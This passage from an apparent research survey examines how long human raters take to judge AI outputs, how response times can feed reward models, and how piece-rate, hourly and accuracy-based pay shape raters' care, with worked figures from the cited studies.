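But the three verdicts in a group overlap. If a rater prefers summary A to B and B to C, the choice between A and C usually follows. Three separate yes-or-no choices have eight possible outcomes, but three summaries can be ranked in only six ways, so the researchers calculate that a group provides 2.58 bits of information instead of 3. Grouping still saves time, at about 2.7 minutes per bit instead of 4.

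The same problem arises when raters rank several outputs. If a rater takes twelve minutes to rank four answers, a dataset may list six comparisons, one for each pair, at two minutes each, even though the rater spent twelve minutes on the item. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes raters scoring each output and then ranking all the outputs for the prompt. A screenshot of the interface shows a total time of 5 minutes 39 seconds on page 3 of 11. If that total covers all the pages so far, the rater had spent around two to three minutes on each. If it covers only the current page, the rater had already spent more than five and a half minutes on that page.

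Timers also keep running when raters stop working. If a rater takes three minutes on each of nine items and leaves the tenth open in a browser tab for an hour, the average is 8.7 minutes and the median is three. If raters in the WebGPT project had left one comparison in twenty open for an extra hour, that would account for three of the ten minutes. A median is much less sensitive to such gaps, but comparing one study's median with another's average would make the first study's raters seem faster than they were.

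Deleting long times can make the average too low, because it removes the items on which raters stopped to look something up as well as the times when a tab was left idle. Bulian and colleagues left a small number of times above 60 seconds out of one chart to make it easier to read, which is harmless if the average still includes them.

Averages over items also give more weight to raters who complete more items. If two raters each work ten hours, one taking five minutes per item and the other fifteen, they complete 120 and 40 items. The average time per item is then 7.5 minutes, although the average of the two raters' individual times is ten. Five of the 56 contractors on the WebGPT project supplied about half of its data, so its ten-minute average largely reflects those five people's pace.

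Some projects also select raters for speed. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* kept only raters who met a minimum standard for both speed and agreement with the researchers. Raters earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they completed, so the speed requirement, not their pay, gave them a reason to hurry. Judging times from such a group are weak evidence of how long an unselected rater would want.

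A single average can also combine different tasks. Nakano and colleagues designed a procedure in which raters assessed the references, marked how well each claim was supported, and compared the answers on several qualities before giving an overall verdict. For most of the project, they required the full procedure on only 10% of comparisons and made everything except the final verdict optional on the rest. If the full procedure took 25 minutes, the other comparisons would have averaged about eight.

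### Time to read and time to check

The table below compares the recorded times with the time needed to read each item once at the average speed of 238 words a minute given earlier. The word counts for the book summaries and the ordinary chat answers are assumptions.

| Item | Minutes to read once | Minutes recorded or allowed | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate answer of 90 words | 0.4 | Up to about 1 for each of eight qualities | Several |
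| Book passage and two 100-word summaries | 3.3 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Reddit post of 380 words and two 25-word summaries | 1.8 | 2 to 8 | 0.2 to 6 |
| Two chat answers of 400 words and a short prompt | 3.6 | 7 | 3.4 |
| Two chat answers of 2,048 tokens | 12.9 | 7 | None |
| Math solution of 250 words | 1.1 | 0.75 | None |
| Story of 5,000 words | 21 | 0.9 to 1.2 | None |

Raters of short answers have time to read them twice and think. Raters who compare summaries can probably notice when one contradicts the passage, but they have less than a minute to go back to the text and check anything they are unsure of. The estimate of total hours for the Reddit summaries is too vague to determine whether raters had any spare time.

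The seven minutes in Malaviya and colleagues look adequate for answers of ordinary length. But reading two answers of about 1,100 tokens each would take all of that time, and the systems could write answers nearly twice as long. In two of the three versions of the task, raters also saw an average of nine follow-up questions with the user's replies, such as the user's budget for a trip, and had to record whether each answer took account of each reply. After reading two 400-word answers, a rater would have about 11 seconds for each check, with no time set aside for reading the follow-up questions, choosing the better answer or writing the required justification.

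Raters may do little outside checking even when they spend ten minutes on a comparison. Nakano and colleagues did not require raters to research the facts for the comparisons used in training, because they thought this would be difficult and subjective. Raters instead judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. This saves time, since checking a quotation is much faster than searching for one, but a false claim could pass if the system repeated it from a source that looked reliable. For a separate test against human-written answers, Nakano and colleagues gave raters simpler instructions and asked them to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious.

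Programming was the only task in these tables that gave raters a practical way to test an output directly, and Wen and colleagues' raters still accepted almost half of the wrong programs the model wrote after training. Time for checking therefore helps only if raters can use it to run checks that would expose the error.

### What publishers leave out

Most public records of rating work, including the standard datasets of AI comparisons, omit judging times. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the collection of human preferences as one of the most opaque parts of training. According to the book, no open model had been released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it as of 2026. The largest recent releases of human preference data come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series.

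When the time per comparison isn't reported, it is hard to estimate how much human time a dataset took. The *Llama 2* dataset has 1.4 million comparisons, so each minute spent per comparison adds about 23,600 hours of work. The judging alone would have taken about 47,000 hours at two minutes per comparison, and about 236,000 hours at ten minutes, as in the WebGPT project.

They also make it hard to choose between ways of collecting ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students rate 720 items from a dataset Anthropic released. The students scored the two answers to each prompt separately, from 1 to 5, and compared them side by side at another time. Developers generally prefer comparisons because they think people judge them more reliably.

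Dsouza and Kovatchev found no support for that view. Pairs of students reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.48 on the separate scores and 0.43 on the comparisons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the formats are about equally reliable, the faster one is the better choice, but the study does not report judging times. A comparison takes one decision instead of two, but the rater has to keep both answers in mind and may go back and forth between them. Any timings would also have needed careful interpretation, because the same students judged the same answers in both formats and probably read them faster the second time.

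## Using response times when learning from preferences

The time a rater takes to choose between two answers may indicate how strong the preference is, which preference datasets usually don't record. A rater who chooses within seconds probably found one answer much better, while one who hesitates for minutes probably thought the two were close. Since 2024, several research groups have proposed training reward models on these times as well as on the choices. Recording the time takes no extra work from raters, unlike asking them how strong their preference is.

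*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* illustrates the idea with an online shop. Shoppers skip most of the products the shop recommends, so skips alone don't distinguish products they dislike from products they nearly bought. If they skip disliked products quickly and hesitate over those they nearly bought, their response times show the difference.

### Dividing choices by times

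Most of the proposed methods rely on an identity that follows from the drift-diffusion model. Let $c$ be $+1$ if the rater chooses the first answer and $-1$ if the rater chooses the second. The drift $v$ now stands for how much more the rater likes the first answer, whether or not it is the better one. The formulas given earlier imply

$$E[c] = \tanh(av), \qquad E[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{E[c]}{E[T]} = \frac{v}{a}$$

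The identity amounts to the rule that distance equals speed times time. The evidence ends at $+a$ or $-a$, so it covers an average distance of $a\,E[c]$. It moves at an average speed of $v$ for an average time of $E[T]$, so $a\,E[c] = v\,E[T]$.

With $v = 0.5$ and $a = 1$, the mean choice is 0.462 and the mean decision time is 0.924 minutes. Their ratio is 0.462 / 0.924 = 0.5, which equals $v$. The table repeats the calculation for stronger preferences with the same boundary.

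| Preference $v$ | Share choosing the first answer | Mean choice | Mean decision time (minutes) | Mean choice ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.462 | 0.924 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.762 | 0.762 | 1 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.964 | 0.482 | 2 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.332 | 3 |

When $v$ rises from 2 to 3, the share choosing the first answer barely changes, but the mean time falls by almost a third. Response times therefore help most when the preference is strong. When it is weak, the choices vary enough to show its strength without response times.

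The ratio measures $v/a$, so it also depends on how cautious the rater is. A rater with a preference of 0.5 has a ratio of 0.5 if their boundary is 1, but 0.25 if it is 2. A reward model trained on choices alone learns $2av$, so doubling the boundary makes the same preference look twice as strong. Multiplying the two quantities gives $2v^2$, which does not depend on the boundary. Researchers have built estimators on this product, but in the simulations in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* these estimators performed less consistently than the simple ratio.

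The identity also applies to averages, not single judgments. One rater's choice on one pair gives a ratio of $\pm 1/T$, and the average of $1/T$ is larger than one divided by the average of $T$. A method therefore needs several judgments of the same pair or a way to pool information across pairs. Pooling matters for reward models because, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, large preference datasets typically contain each comparison only once.

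### Estimating preferences from fewer comparisons

The 2024 paper applies the identity to a bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly chooses which pair of options to show a person and must find the person's favorite before a time budget runs out. The method assumes that a person's liking for an option is a weighted sum of the option's features. For each pair, it divides total choices by total response time, and it fits the weights to these ratios by ordinary linear regression.

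The paper's variance formulas show how much information response times can add. If people with a boundary of 1 judge one pair many times, each timed comparison is worth about 1.2 untimed ones at $v = 0.5$, about 6.8 at $v = 2$, and about 34 at $v = 3$. Knowing whether a preference is 2 or 3 helps a reward model weigh one quality against another in pairs that nobody has compared, even though the same answer wins the judged pair either way.

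The researchers tested the method on simulated people, generating their choices and response times from drift-diffusion models fitted to each participant in three human datasets. The method found the simulated person's favorite more often than the same procedure using choices alone. It also beat a strategy of asking mainly about close pairs, which give more information per choice but take longer to answer. Because the simulated people followed the model that the method assumes, these tests could not show what happens when real people depart from that model.

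Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapted the identity to reward models that are neural networks. The system then has to predict the average time for pairs it has seen only once, and any mistake in that prediction distorts the estimated preference. Their solution has two stages. First, they fit a rough reward model $\tilde r$ to the choices and a rough prediction $t$ of the average time. Then they train the final reward model $r$ to minimize the average of

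$$\big(c - (T - t)\,\tilde r - r\,t\big)^2$$

where $r$ and $\tilde r$ stand for the difference between the two answers' scores. Rearranged, the expression inside the brackets is $(c - T\tilde r) + t(\tilde r - r)$, so a mistake in $t$ has little effect if the rough reward model is nearly right. Suppose the true preference is 2, the rough model gives 1.8, and the predicted time is 10% too long. Simply dividing the mean choice by the predicted time gives 1.82, while the two-stage method gives 1.98.

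Sawarni and colleagues proved that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, the choice-only method's error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows only polynomially. They simulated the choices and response times in all their experiments. The most realistic experiment used a dataset of AI-generated images, but with an existing reward model instead of human raters.

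### Raters who disagree with each other

These two methods assume that everyone who judges a pair has the same preference. Echenique and colleagues show what can go wrong when preferences differ. Suppose 70% of raters slightly prefer A ($v = 0.5$) and 30% strongly prefer B ($v = -2$), all with a boundary of 1. The average preference is −0.25, which favors B, but 52% of the choices go to A. The simple ratio still slightly favors A, because the mean choice is 0.034 and the mean time is 0.79 minutes.

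Echenique and colleagues instead weight each choice by its own response time. They derived the weights so that the weighted choices average to $v$ for any value of $v$, and therefore to the mean $v$ of any mixture of raters. With a boundary of 1, a choice made after 15 seconds counts for 3.0, one after 30 seconds for 1.0, one after a minute for 0.16 and one after two minutes for 0.004. They also estimate the boundary from the times. They prove that the estimated average preference approaches the true one as data accumulate, even if every rater is anonymous and judges only one pair. Choices without response times cannot identify that average, however many the researchers collect.

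In simulations, the choice-only method's error stopped shrinking as the data grew, while the error of the method that also used response times kept falling. The researchers also tested both methods on human data, using 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They compared the direction of the estimated weights on money and delay with that of the average of the participants' individual weights. The similarity was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993–0.994 without, where 1 is perfect. The practical gain was small because both methods came very close to the target.

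The method also assumes that all raters are equally cautious. If they aren't, a naturally quick decider would have more influence on the average than a slow one with equally strong views.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study how to predict the choices of a new kind of rater without retraining. Their system is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that reads a few of the new rater's past comparisons and predicts the next one. They prove that a simplified transformer given only choices will mispredict some new raters even with unlimited examples, because strong preferences of different strengths lead to nearly the same choices and a fixed linear readout cannot recover the difference. Adding response times removes this compression. The proof requires many people with identical preferences to judge each pair,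 so that the system can divide their average choice by their average response time.

Sun and colleagues tested a simplified transformer and GPT-2, an older language model, on raters unlike those in training. Adding simulated response times raised the transformer's accuracy from 78% to 89% and GPT-2's from 69% to 88%. On raters similar to those in training, both systems did slightly worse with response times than without. The researchers also used human response times from an experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of snacks that a lottery would award. Given 16 past choices from new participants, GPT-2 predicted 63% of choices correctly without response times and about 71% with them.

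### Reading, distraction and careless clicks

The human response times in these experiments come from choices about snacks and payments, where people need little time to take in the options. A rater comparing two AI answers spends most of the time reading. The usual correction subtracts a fixed amount from each response time for everything except deciding, but reading time varies with the length of the answers. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that the amount may depend on the text.

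The earlier rater, with $v = 0.5$ and $a = 1$, needs 0.92 minutes to decide. Reading an 850-word item adds 3.6 minutes, for a total of 4.5 minutes. Dividing the mean choice by this total gives 0.10. If the two answers are twice as long, the ratio falls to 0.06, although the rater's preference is the same. A reward model trained on total times would therefore underestimate the strength of preferences between long answers relative to short ones.

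Distraction has a similar effect. In the earlier example of a rater who left one of ten items open for an hour, the preference would look about a third as strong as it is. Sawarni and colleagues cap very long times, mainly to make their proofs work, but the cap would also limit this error.

Careless raters inflate the estimate if they share a habit. Suppose that raters with $v = 0.5$ and $a = 1$ click instantly on 30% of items. If those clicks are random, the ratio of mean choice to mean time stays at 0.5, because both fall in the same proportion. But if the raters always click the longer answer, and the first answer is longer, the ratio rises to 0.96. An estimate from choices alone would overstate the preference by 46%, and using the times as well raises the overstatement to 93%. The weights used by Echenique and colleagues are even more sensitive to fast clicks. A choice made after three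 seconds gets a weight of 19, more than a hundred times the weight of a choice made after a minute. Very short times can reveal carelessness, so a developer would have to remove such ratings before using the rest.

### Comparing times only within groups

ResponseRank, the method proposed by Kaufmann and colleagues, avoids the identity altogether and uses only the order of response times among similar items. It works in three steps:

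1. Sort the comparisons into groups in which times are comparable, such as all the comparisons by one rater.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest.
3. Train the reward model so that the winning answer scores higher than the losing one in every comparison, and by a wider margin in the faster comparisons.

The method never compares a slow reader's times with a fast reader's, and an hour's interruption only moves an item to the bottom of its group. If a group contains a single comparison, training is the same as in the standard method, so developers can mix timed and untimed data.

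In simulations where groups of raters worked at different speeds, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data to match the choice-only method. It lost most of this advantage when it ignored the groups. A method that assumed a fixed formula linking time to preference strength did worse than the choice-only method.

Kaufmann and colleagues then tried the method on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons of written answers that, unusually, records response times. It covers 227 crowdworkers, and four people judged each comparison. Even after the researchers grouped comparisons by rater and by length, response times were not a useful signal of preference strength. When they ranked comparisons by how far the four raters agreed, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 3.0 percentage points. Ranking them by whether raters had called their preference slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be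 due to chance.

This is the only experiment on these five methods with human response times for judgments of written answers, so it is the most relevant to training AI systems. The researchers suggest that the times were uninformative because they included the time raters spent recording the strength of their preference, judging several qualities and writing justifications. A simpler rating form might give better results, but they did not test one. Agreement between raters worked better than response times, but developers have to pay several raters per comparison to measure it, whereas recording times costs almost nothing.

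### Ratings without a settled preference

All these methods assume that raters have a preference whose strength can be measured. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that ratings often do not reflect genuine preferences. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and often construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant. Ghafouri and colleagues expect this to be most common when raters judge abstract or value-laden qualities such as harmfulness, and less common when one answer is clearly better.

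Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters also changes whose views the data represent, so these figures don't prove that the removed ratings were meaningless.

In the drift-diffusion model, a rater with no preference has $v = 0$. Such raters take a long time on average and choose each answer equally often, so the ratio is correctly near zero. But a real person with no opinion may quickly choose based on a superficial cue, such as a confident tone, and the methods would then estimate a strong preference. Response times alone cannot distinguish this from a genuine strong preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking raters the same question again in a later session, with different wording and the answers in a different order. A preference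 that stays the same is more likely to be genuine.

When answers can be right or wrong, evaluators may quickly and consistently prefer a persuasive wrong one, as in the earlier examples of negative drift. Adding response times would then only give a more precise estimate of the mistaken preference.

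## Payment per item and payment per hour

How long a rater spends on an item depends on pay as well as on the strength of their preference. Malaviya and colleagues paid $1.75 for a seven-minute comparison. This is a piece rate, so faster raters earn more per hour. If the employer pays $15 an hour instead, raters gain nothing by hurrying, and the employer bears the cost of slow work.

| Minutes on the item | Rater's hourly earnings at $1.75 an item | Employer's cost per item at $15 an hour |
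|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | $30.00 | $0.88 |
| 7 | $15.00 | $1.75 |
| 12.9 | $8.14 | $3.23 |

The last row gives the time it takes to read two answers of that study's maximum length once. A rater paid per item who stops for two minutes to check a doubtful claim gives up about 50 cents in earnings from the next item. With hourly pay, the employer pays 50 cents for the check, but also pays the same amount if the rater spends two minutes looking at a phone.

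How much a rater gains from speed also depends on whether more work is available. Malaviya and colleagues let each person judge at most three comparisons, so a fast rater could not earn more than $5.25 from the project, but could finish in ten minutes instead of 21 and start another job. Raters could also swap questions on unfamiliar topics for others. This lets them avoid topics they can't judge, but a rater paid per item could also use it to avoid items that look slow.

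### When quantity is easier to measure than quality

The best-known evidence for piece rates comes from Edward Lazear's (2000) study of the Safelite Glass Corporation, which switched its windshield installers from hourly wages to payment per windshield. The firm became 44% more productive and its workers earned more, according to Mao, Kamar and colleagues in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (2013). They add that company policy discouraged workers from doing the job badly to finish sooner. Careless ratings look the same as careful ones, so they are also harder to detect than badly fitted windshields, which tend to be noticed when they leak.

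In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled a worker whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Rating work fits this description because it is easy to count the items rated but hard to measure the care behind each verdict. In their model, the more the employer pays for the measurable part, the more attention the worker takes away from the rest. An employer may therefore do better by paying less for quantity, or by paying a fixed wage, as long as people will do some careful work without extra pay for it.

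The drift-diffusion model gives an idea of how strong the temptation can be. The table uses the earlier rater with a drift of 0.5 and two minutes of fixed time per item.

| Boundary | Accuracy | Minutes per item | Items per hour | Earnings per hour at $1.75 an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 7.4 | 8.1 | $14 |
| 2 | 88% | 5.0 | 11.9 | $21 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.9 | 20.5 | $36 |

The buyer pays $1.75 per verdict in every row and, without gold labels, cannot tell which row describes the rater. On an hourly wage, the rater would earn the same in every row and have no financial reason to rush. But the rater would also have no financial reason to do much work, so employers who pay by the hour usually monitor output.

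### Pay by the item, by the minute and by the mark

Mao and colleagues tested these incentives on Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers search for planets around other stars. A planet that passes in front of its star dims it slightly, so participants examine graphs of stars' brightness and draw a box around anything that looks like a dip. The researchers chose 250 graphs to which astronomers had added simulated dips, which served as gold labels, and 750 without any. They hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to be paid per graph, per minute or per box drawn.

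None of the payments depended on accuracy. To prevent the most obvious abuses, the researchers required at least five seconds per graph, allowed at most eight boxes on each, and ended a session after three minutes of inactivity. People could stop whenever they liked, with a limit of one hour or 200 graphs. In the main experiment, 356 people examined more than 17,000 graphs.

| Payment | Seconds per graph | Hourly earnings | Share of boxes that were correct | Share of dips found |
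|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.31 cents per graph | 21.4 | $5.58 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| 8 cents per minute | 34.7 | $4.80 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| 1.97 cents per box | 28.0 | $4.80 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| None (volunteers) | About 50 | – | 65.6% | 51.8% |

People paid per minute spent 62% longer on each graph than people paid per graph, and they were more accurate on both measures, by four or five percentage points. At 8 cents a minute, each graph cost about 4.6 cents, 40% more than the per-graph rate. On the hardest graphs, people paid per graph found the smallest share of dips by a clear margin.

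Some of the extra time was idle, as people paid per minute were inactive for 14.9% of their sessions, compared with 9.7% for people paid per graph. Excluding inactive time, the per-minute group still spent about 50% longer on each graph. Any pause of 30 seconds or more counted as inactivity, so some of this time may have been spent studying the graph without touching the mouse.

People paid per box drew 1.90 boxes per graph, while the other two paid groups drew fewer than 1.4. A smaller share of the per-box group's boxes were correct. Mao and colleagues had suspected that people might honestly "see" more dips when paid for each one. A rater of AI outputs paid for each fault reported might likewise find more faults, some of them imaginary.

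No worker behaved as badly as a purely selfish one would have. Many said they stopped because they were unsure whether their work was good enough. Some wanted to do a good job, and some feared rejection. Rejected work on Mechanical Turk is unpaid and lowers the worker's approval rating, which many employers use to screen applicants. Per-item pay on such a platform therefore carries some penalty for poor work, even when the employer never mentions one.

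In an earlier pilot, Mao and colleagues set a piece rate that paid more than they intended. They based the pay per graph on the volunteers' pace, aiming for about $4.80 an hour, but the paid workers went faster and earned $8.06. If raters of chat answers beat their allotted time by the same proportion, they would earn about $25 an hour at the $1.75 rate and take about four minutes instead of seven. For the main experiment, Mao and colleagues cut the pay per graph by 41%, and the average time per graph fell from 24.9 to 21.4 seconds. The two groups took part at different times, so the lower rate may not explain the change.

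Comparisons like this one are very rare, and none of the experiments in this part of the literature tests per-item against hourly pay for people judging AI outputs. Studies of text labeling usually vary something else. For example, He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, had 415 people label 3,177 pieces of scientific abstracts and compared two interfaces and eight ways of combining the labels, but not ways of paying. Raters paid per item can save much more time by skimming two long answers than by skimming a graph that takes half a minute to inspect. The gap between the pay schemes could therefore be larger for AI outputs, but its size can't be estimated from the Planet Hunters data.

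### Paying more for each item

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested whether raising a piece rate improves the work, using two tasks on Mechanical Turk that let people complete as many items as they wanted at a fixed price each. Higher pay led people to complete more items but not to do them better, and those who were already doing poor work produced more of it. In an interview with The Penn Gazette, *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*, Watts described the relationship between pay and the amount of work as clearly linear.

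One possible reason is that people base their idea of fair pay on what they are offered. In a survey after the task, Mason and Watts's participants said that fair pay would be more than they had received, and those who had received more gave higher figures. Raters on a higher rate may therefore feel no better paid than those on a lower rate, and no more obliged to take care.

Mason and Watts also compared piece rates with a quota scheme, in which people were paid only after finishing a whole bundle of work. People put in more effort under the quota. Someone who stops halfway through a bundle loses the payment for the work already done in that bundle, which is a strong reason to finish but not necessarily to do the work well.

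Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, got a different result for pay level. They asked 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 spelling errors inserted. Everyone accepted the job at 50 cents, and some learned only after accepting that they would receive an extra dollar regardless of performance, so the higher pay could not have attracted a different kind of worker. These workers found 1.3 more errors on average (6.5% of the 20) than people who received only the 50 cents. A bonus for people who found most of the errors achieved the same improvement at an average cost of 97 cents a person.

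The researchers attribute the effect to what workers believe they must do to get paid. They guaranteed some participants the 50 cents if they found a single error, which was easy because the first one was in the opening lines. When there was no bonus, people with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors than people without it. Those without the guarantee apparently worked harder because they did not know how much would be enough, and people with more pay at stake had more to lose from a rejection. This uncertainty is smaller when a task is easy or the instructions make the standard clear, which might be why Mason and Watts and several others found no effect of pay on quality.

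Guaranteeing payment in rating projects is fairer to raters, but this account implies that it also removes one of their reasons to be careful, so employers need to give them another.

Higher pay can improve accuracy only in tasks where more effort improves it. In the proofreading task, workers found 0.42 more errors for each extra minute they spent. Slower workers also did better at spotting differences between pairs of images, and higher pay improved accuracy in that task too. But when Ho and colleagues asked workers to transcribe handwriting or short recordings of heavily accented speech, slower workers were no more accurate, and bonuses for accuracy made little or no difference. Workers without a bonus transcribed 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, which left little room for improvement. For the recordings, accuracy was only 75.4%, and the researchers suspect that workers were limited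 by what they could make out.

Rating AI outputs involves both kinds of task. Searching a long answer for a contradiction is much like proofreading, and better pay might lead raters to read the answer twice. Judging a proof that uses mathematics the rater has never studied is more like transcribing an accent the rater can't follow. Pay can move a rater along Wickelgren's curve toward slower, more accurate work, but it can't raise the curve's maximum accuracy.

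Ho and colleagues suggest that employers run a small pilot at a fixed rate and plot each worker's time against the quality of their work before deciding whether to pay for performance. The pilot is cheap, but it shares the weakness of other comparisons between people who chose their own pace.

### What raters say about pay and effort

Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed people who do language annotation and other work on Mechanical Turk. They received 207 responses and dropped 59 as spam or incomplete. The lowest pay respondents would accept for a task averaged $13.72 an hour, with a median of $12. About half (49.3%) said that higher regular pay made them put in more effort, and 73.0% said the same of bonuses, although some trusted only employers with a good reputation to pay them.

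Very high piece rates can make raters rush. Any qualified worker can usually take items from a shared batch until none are left, and one respondent said that extremely high rates make people hurry to complete as many items as they can before others take the rest. Careful raters face the same pressure as careless ones, because the batch shrinks while they work. A cap on items per person, such as the three comparisons that Malaviya and colleagues allowed, removes most of that pressure. Huang and colleagues recommend paying around $15 an hour but not much more, and spending any spare money on bonuses.

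Employers sometimes set a minimum time to discourage rushing. One of He and colleagues' two interfaces had a time lock to prevent hasty submissions. But 41.5% of Huang and colleagues' respondents said they do other things until a task's minimum time has passed. A minimum time therefore lengthens the recorded time without necessarily lengthening the judging time, which makes response times less reliable for analysis. Respondents also complained about maximum times. One described working conscientiously on a task, only to have the time expire before they could submit.

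These are self-reports from workers who happened to see the survey early, and some answers are hard to reconcile with other evidence. About 70% of respondents said they earned more on Mechanical Turk than they would elsewhere, although Huang and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis that put the median wage on the platform at $1.77 an hour. Their answers about what would make them work harder may be no more reliable.

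### Timers, quotas and unpaid minutes

Hourly figures usually leave out the time raters spend looking for work, reading instructions and waiting. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites a report that crowdworkers spend 18 unpaid minutes for every paid hour. At that ratio, a nominal $15 an hour comes to $11.54, less than the median rate that Huang and colleagues' respondents said they would accept. A separate study found that counting such time lowered median earnings on Mechanical Turk from $3.76 to $2.83 an hour. American minimum-wage law does not set a floor because crowdworkers are classed as independent contractors, whom it does not cover.

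Unpaid reading also pushes raters to hurry through the paid items. Suppose a rater spends 20 unpaid minutes on a project's guidelines and then judges ten items at $1.75 each. At seven minutes an item, the rater earns $17.50 for 90 minutes of work, or $11.67 an hour. To make the intended $15 an hour, the rater has to finish each item in five minutes. A rater who skips the guidelines avoids this problem but judges by the wrong criteria. The same 20 minutes would matter less in a larger project, so the pressure is greatest in short projects with long instructions.

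Employers who pay by the hour tend to control speed in other ways, such as quotas. OpenAI, for example, set a minimum speed for its raters of Reddit summaries. A quota of 12 items an hour gives the rater in the earlier table five minutes per item, which allows 88% accuracy, while a quota of 20 gives three minutes and allows about 73%. Raters cannot earn more by beating a quota, so once they have met it they are under less pressure than with a piece rate. But a rater who needs seven minutes to judge well has to rush or lose the job.

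Most public information about such rules in commercial work comes from workers rather than employers, as with the rater in bianet's article whose client withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Combining hourly pay with a strict timer removes the main advantage of paying by the hour. At $15 an hour with a ten-minute limit, a rater earns $2.50 for a verdict submitted just in time and, if the client withholds the whole payment, nothing for one submitted a minute later. A rater who is still unsure after nine minutes then earns more by guessing than by running over, so items that need eleven minutes get worse verdicts than items that need five.

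A limit on the whole batch avoids this at the same cost. A rater paid for up to 100 minutes on ten items can spend 4 minutes on a clear case and 16 on a difficult one, but still has no financial reason to use the time well.

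## Payment for accuracy

Neither an hourly wage nor a piece rate depends on whether a verdict is right. An employer who wants to pay for accuracy needs a way to score verdicts. The simplest way is to compare them with gold labels, but these are expensive, so researchers have also designed schemes that need few or none.

### Bonuses on items with gold labels

Parrish and colleagues had a gold label for every question in their 90-second debate experiment. They paid raters $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for each correct answer, a low base and large bonus meant to discourage guessing. A rater who is right 65% of the time expects $0.41 per question (0.15 + 0.65 × 0.40), six cents more than the $0.35 expected by a rater who tosses a coin.

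If a guess takes ten seconds and a careful answer takes 90, a careful rater earns the extra six cents at a rate of $2.70 an hour. Moving the whole payment into the bonus would help slightly. At $0.63 per correct answer and no base pay, the careful rater would still expect $0.41, but a rater who guesses would expect only $0.32.

Most rating projects have gold labels for only a share $g$ of their items. Suppose raters can't tell which items these are, and earn a bonus $B$ for each correct verdict on them. Careful work costs the rater $c$ in time and effort and raises accuracy by $\Delta$. On average it then adds $g \times B \times \Delta$ to the rater's pay, so it is worthwhile only if

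$$B \ge \frac{c}{g\,\Delta}$$

Careful work might take two extra minutes per item, worth $0.50 at $15 an hour, and raise accuracy from 50% to 80%. If a tenth of the items have gold labels, the bonus for each correct answer on those items must be at least $16.67 (0.50 / (0.1 × 0.3)) to cover the extra time on average. The table gives the smallest sufficient bonus in other cases.

| Share of items with gold labels | Accuracy gain of 0.3 | Accuracy gain of 0.15 |
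|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.67 | $3.33 |
| 10% | $16.67 | $33.33 |
| 2% | $83.33 | $166.67 |

The average cost does not depend on the share of items with gold labels. A rater with 80% accuracy earns about $1.33 per item in bonuses whether the employer pays $1.67 for a correct verdict on every item or $16.67 on every tenth. But pay becomes more uneven as gold labels become rarer. If the same rater judges 20 items, two of them with gold labels, the rater earns $33.33 with a probability of 64%, $16.67 with a probability of 32%, and nothing with a probability of 4%. An employer who won't pay more than $5 for a single verdict needs gold labels for a third of the items.

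The gain in accuracy depends on the items as well as on the rater. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. At the error rates before the model's task-specific training, they would average $2.36 per verdict, compared with $2.25 for tossing a coin. At the error rates after training, they would average $2.12, 13 cents less than for guessing, despite three minutes of work. When the outputs mislead most careful raters, $\Delta$ is negative, and no bonus for accuracy can make such care more profitable than guessing.

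### Paying for honest confidence

A developer who also wants to know how sure a rater is may pay by a strictly proper scoring rule, a formula under which people earn the most, on average, by stating exactly the probability they believe. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2018) describes such rules as suited to questions whose answer eventually becomes known, such as whether a share index will rise next week. A gold label also provides a known answer to score against.

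One example is the quadratic rule. A rater who states confidence $q$ in a verdict earns $1-(1-q)^2$ if the verdict is right and $1-q^2$ if it is wrong. If the rater's real confidence is $p$, the average payment changes with $q$ at the rate $2(p-q)$, so the rater earns the most on average by stating $q=p$. The table shows the average payment to a rater who is 70% sure. The last column shows the average payment under a simpler rule that pays $q$ for a right verdict and $1-q$ for a wrong one.

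| Stated confidence | Quadratic rule, if right | Quadratic rule, if wrong | Quadratic rule, average | Simpler rule, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
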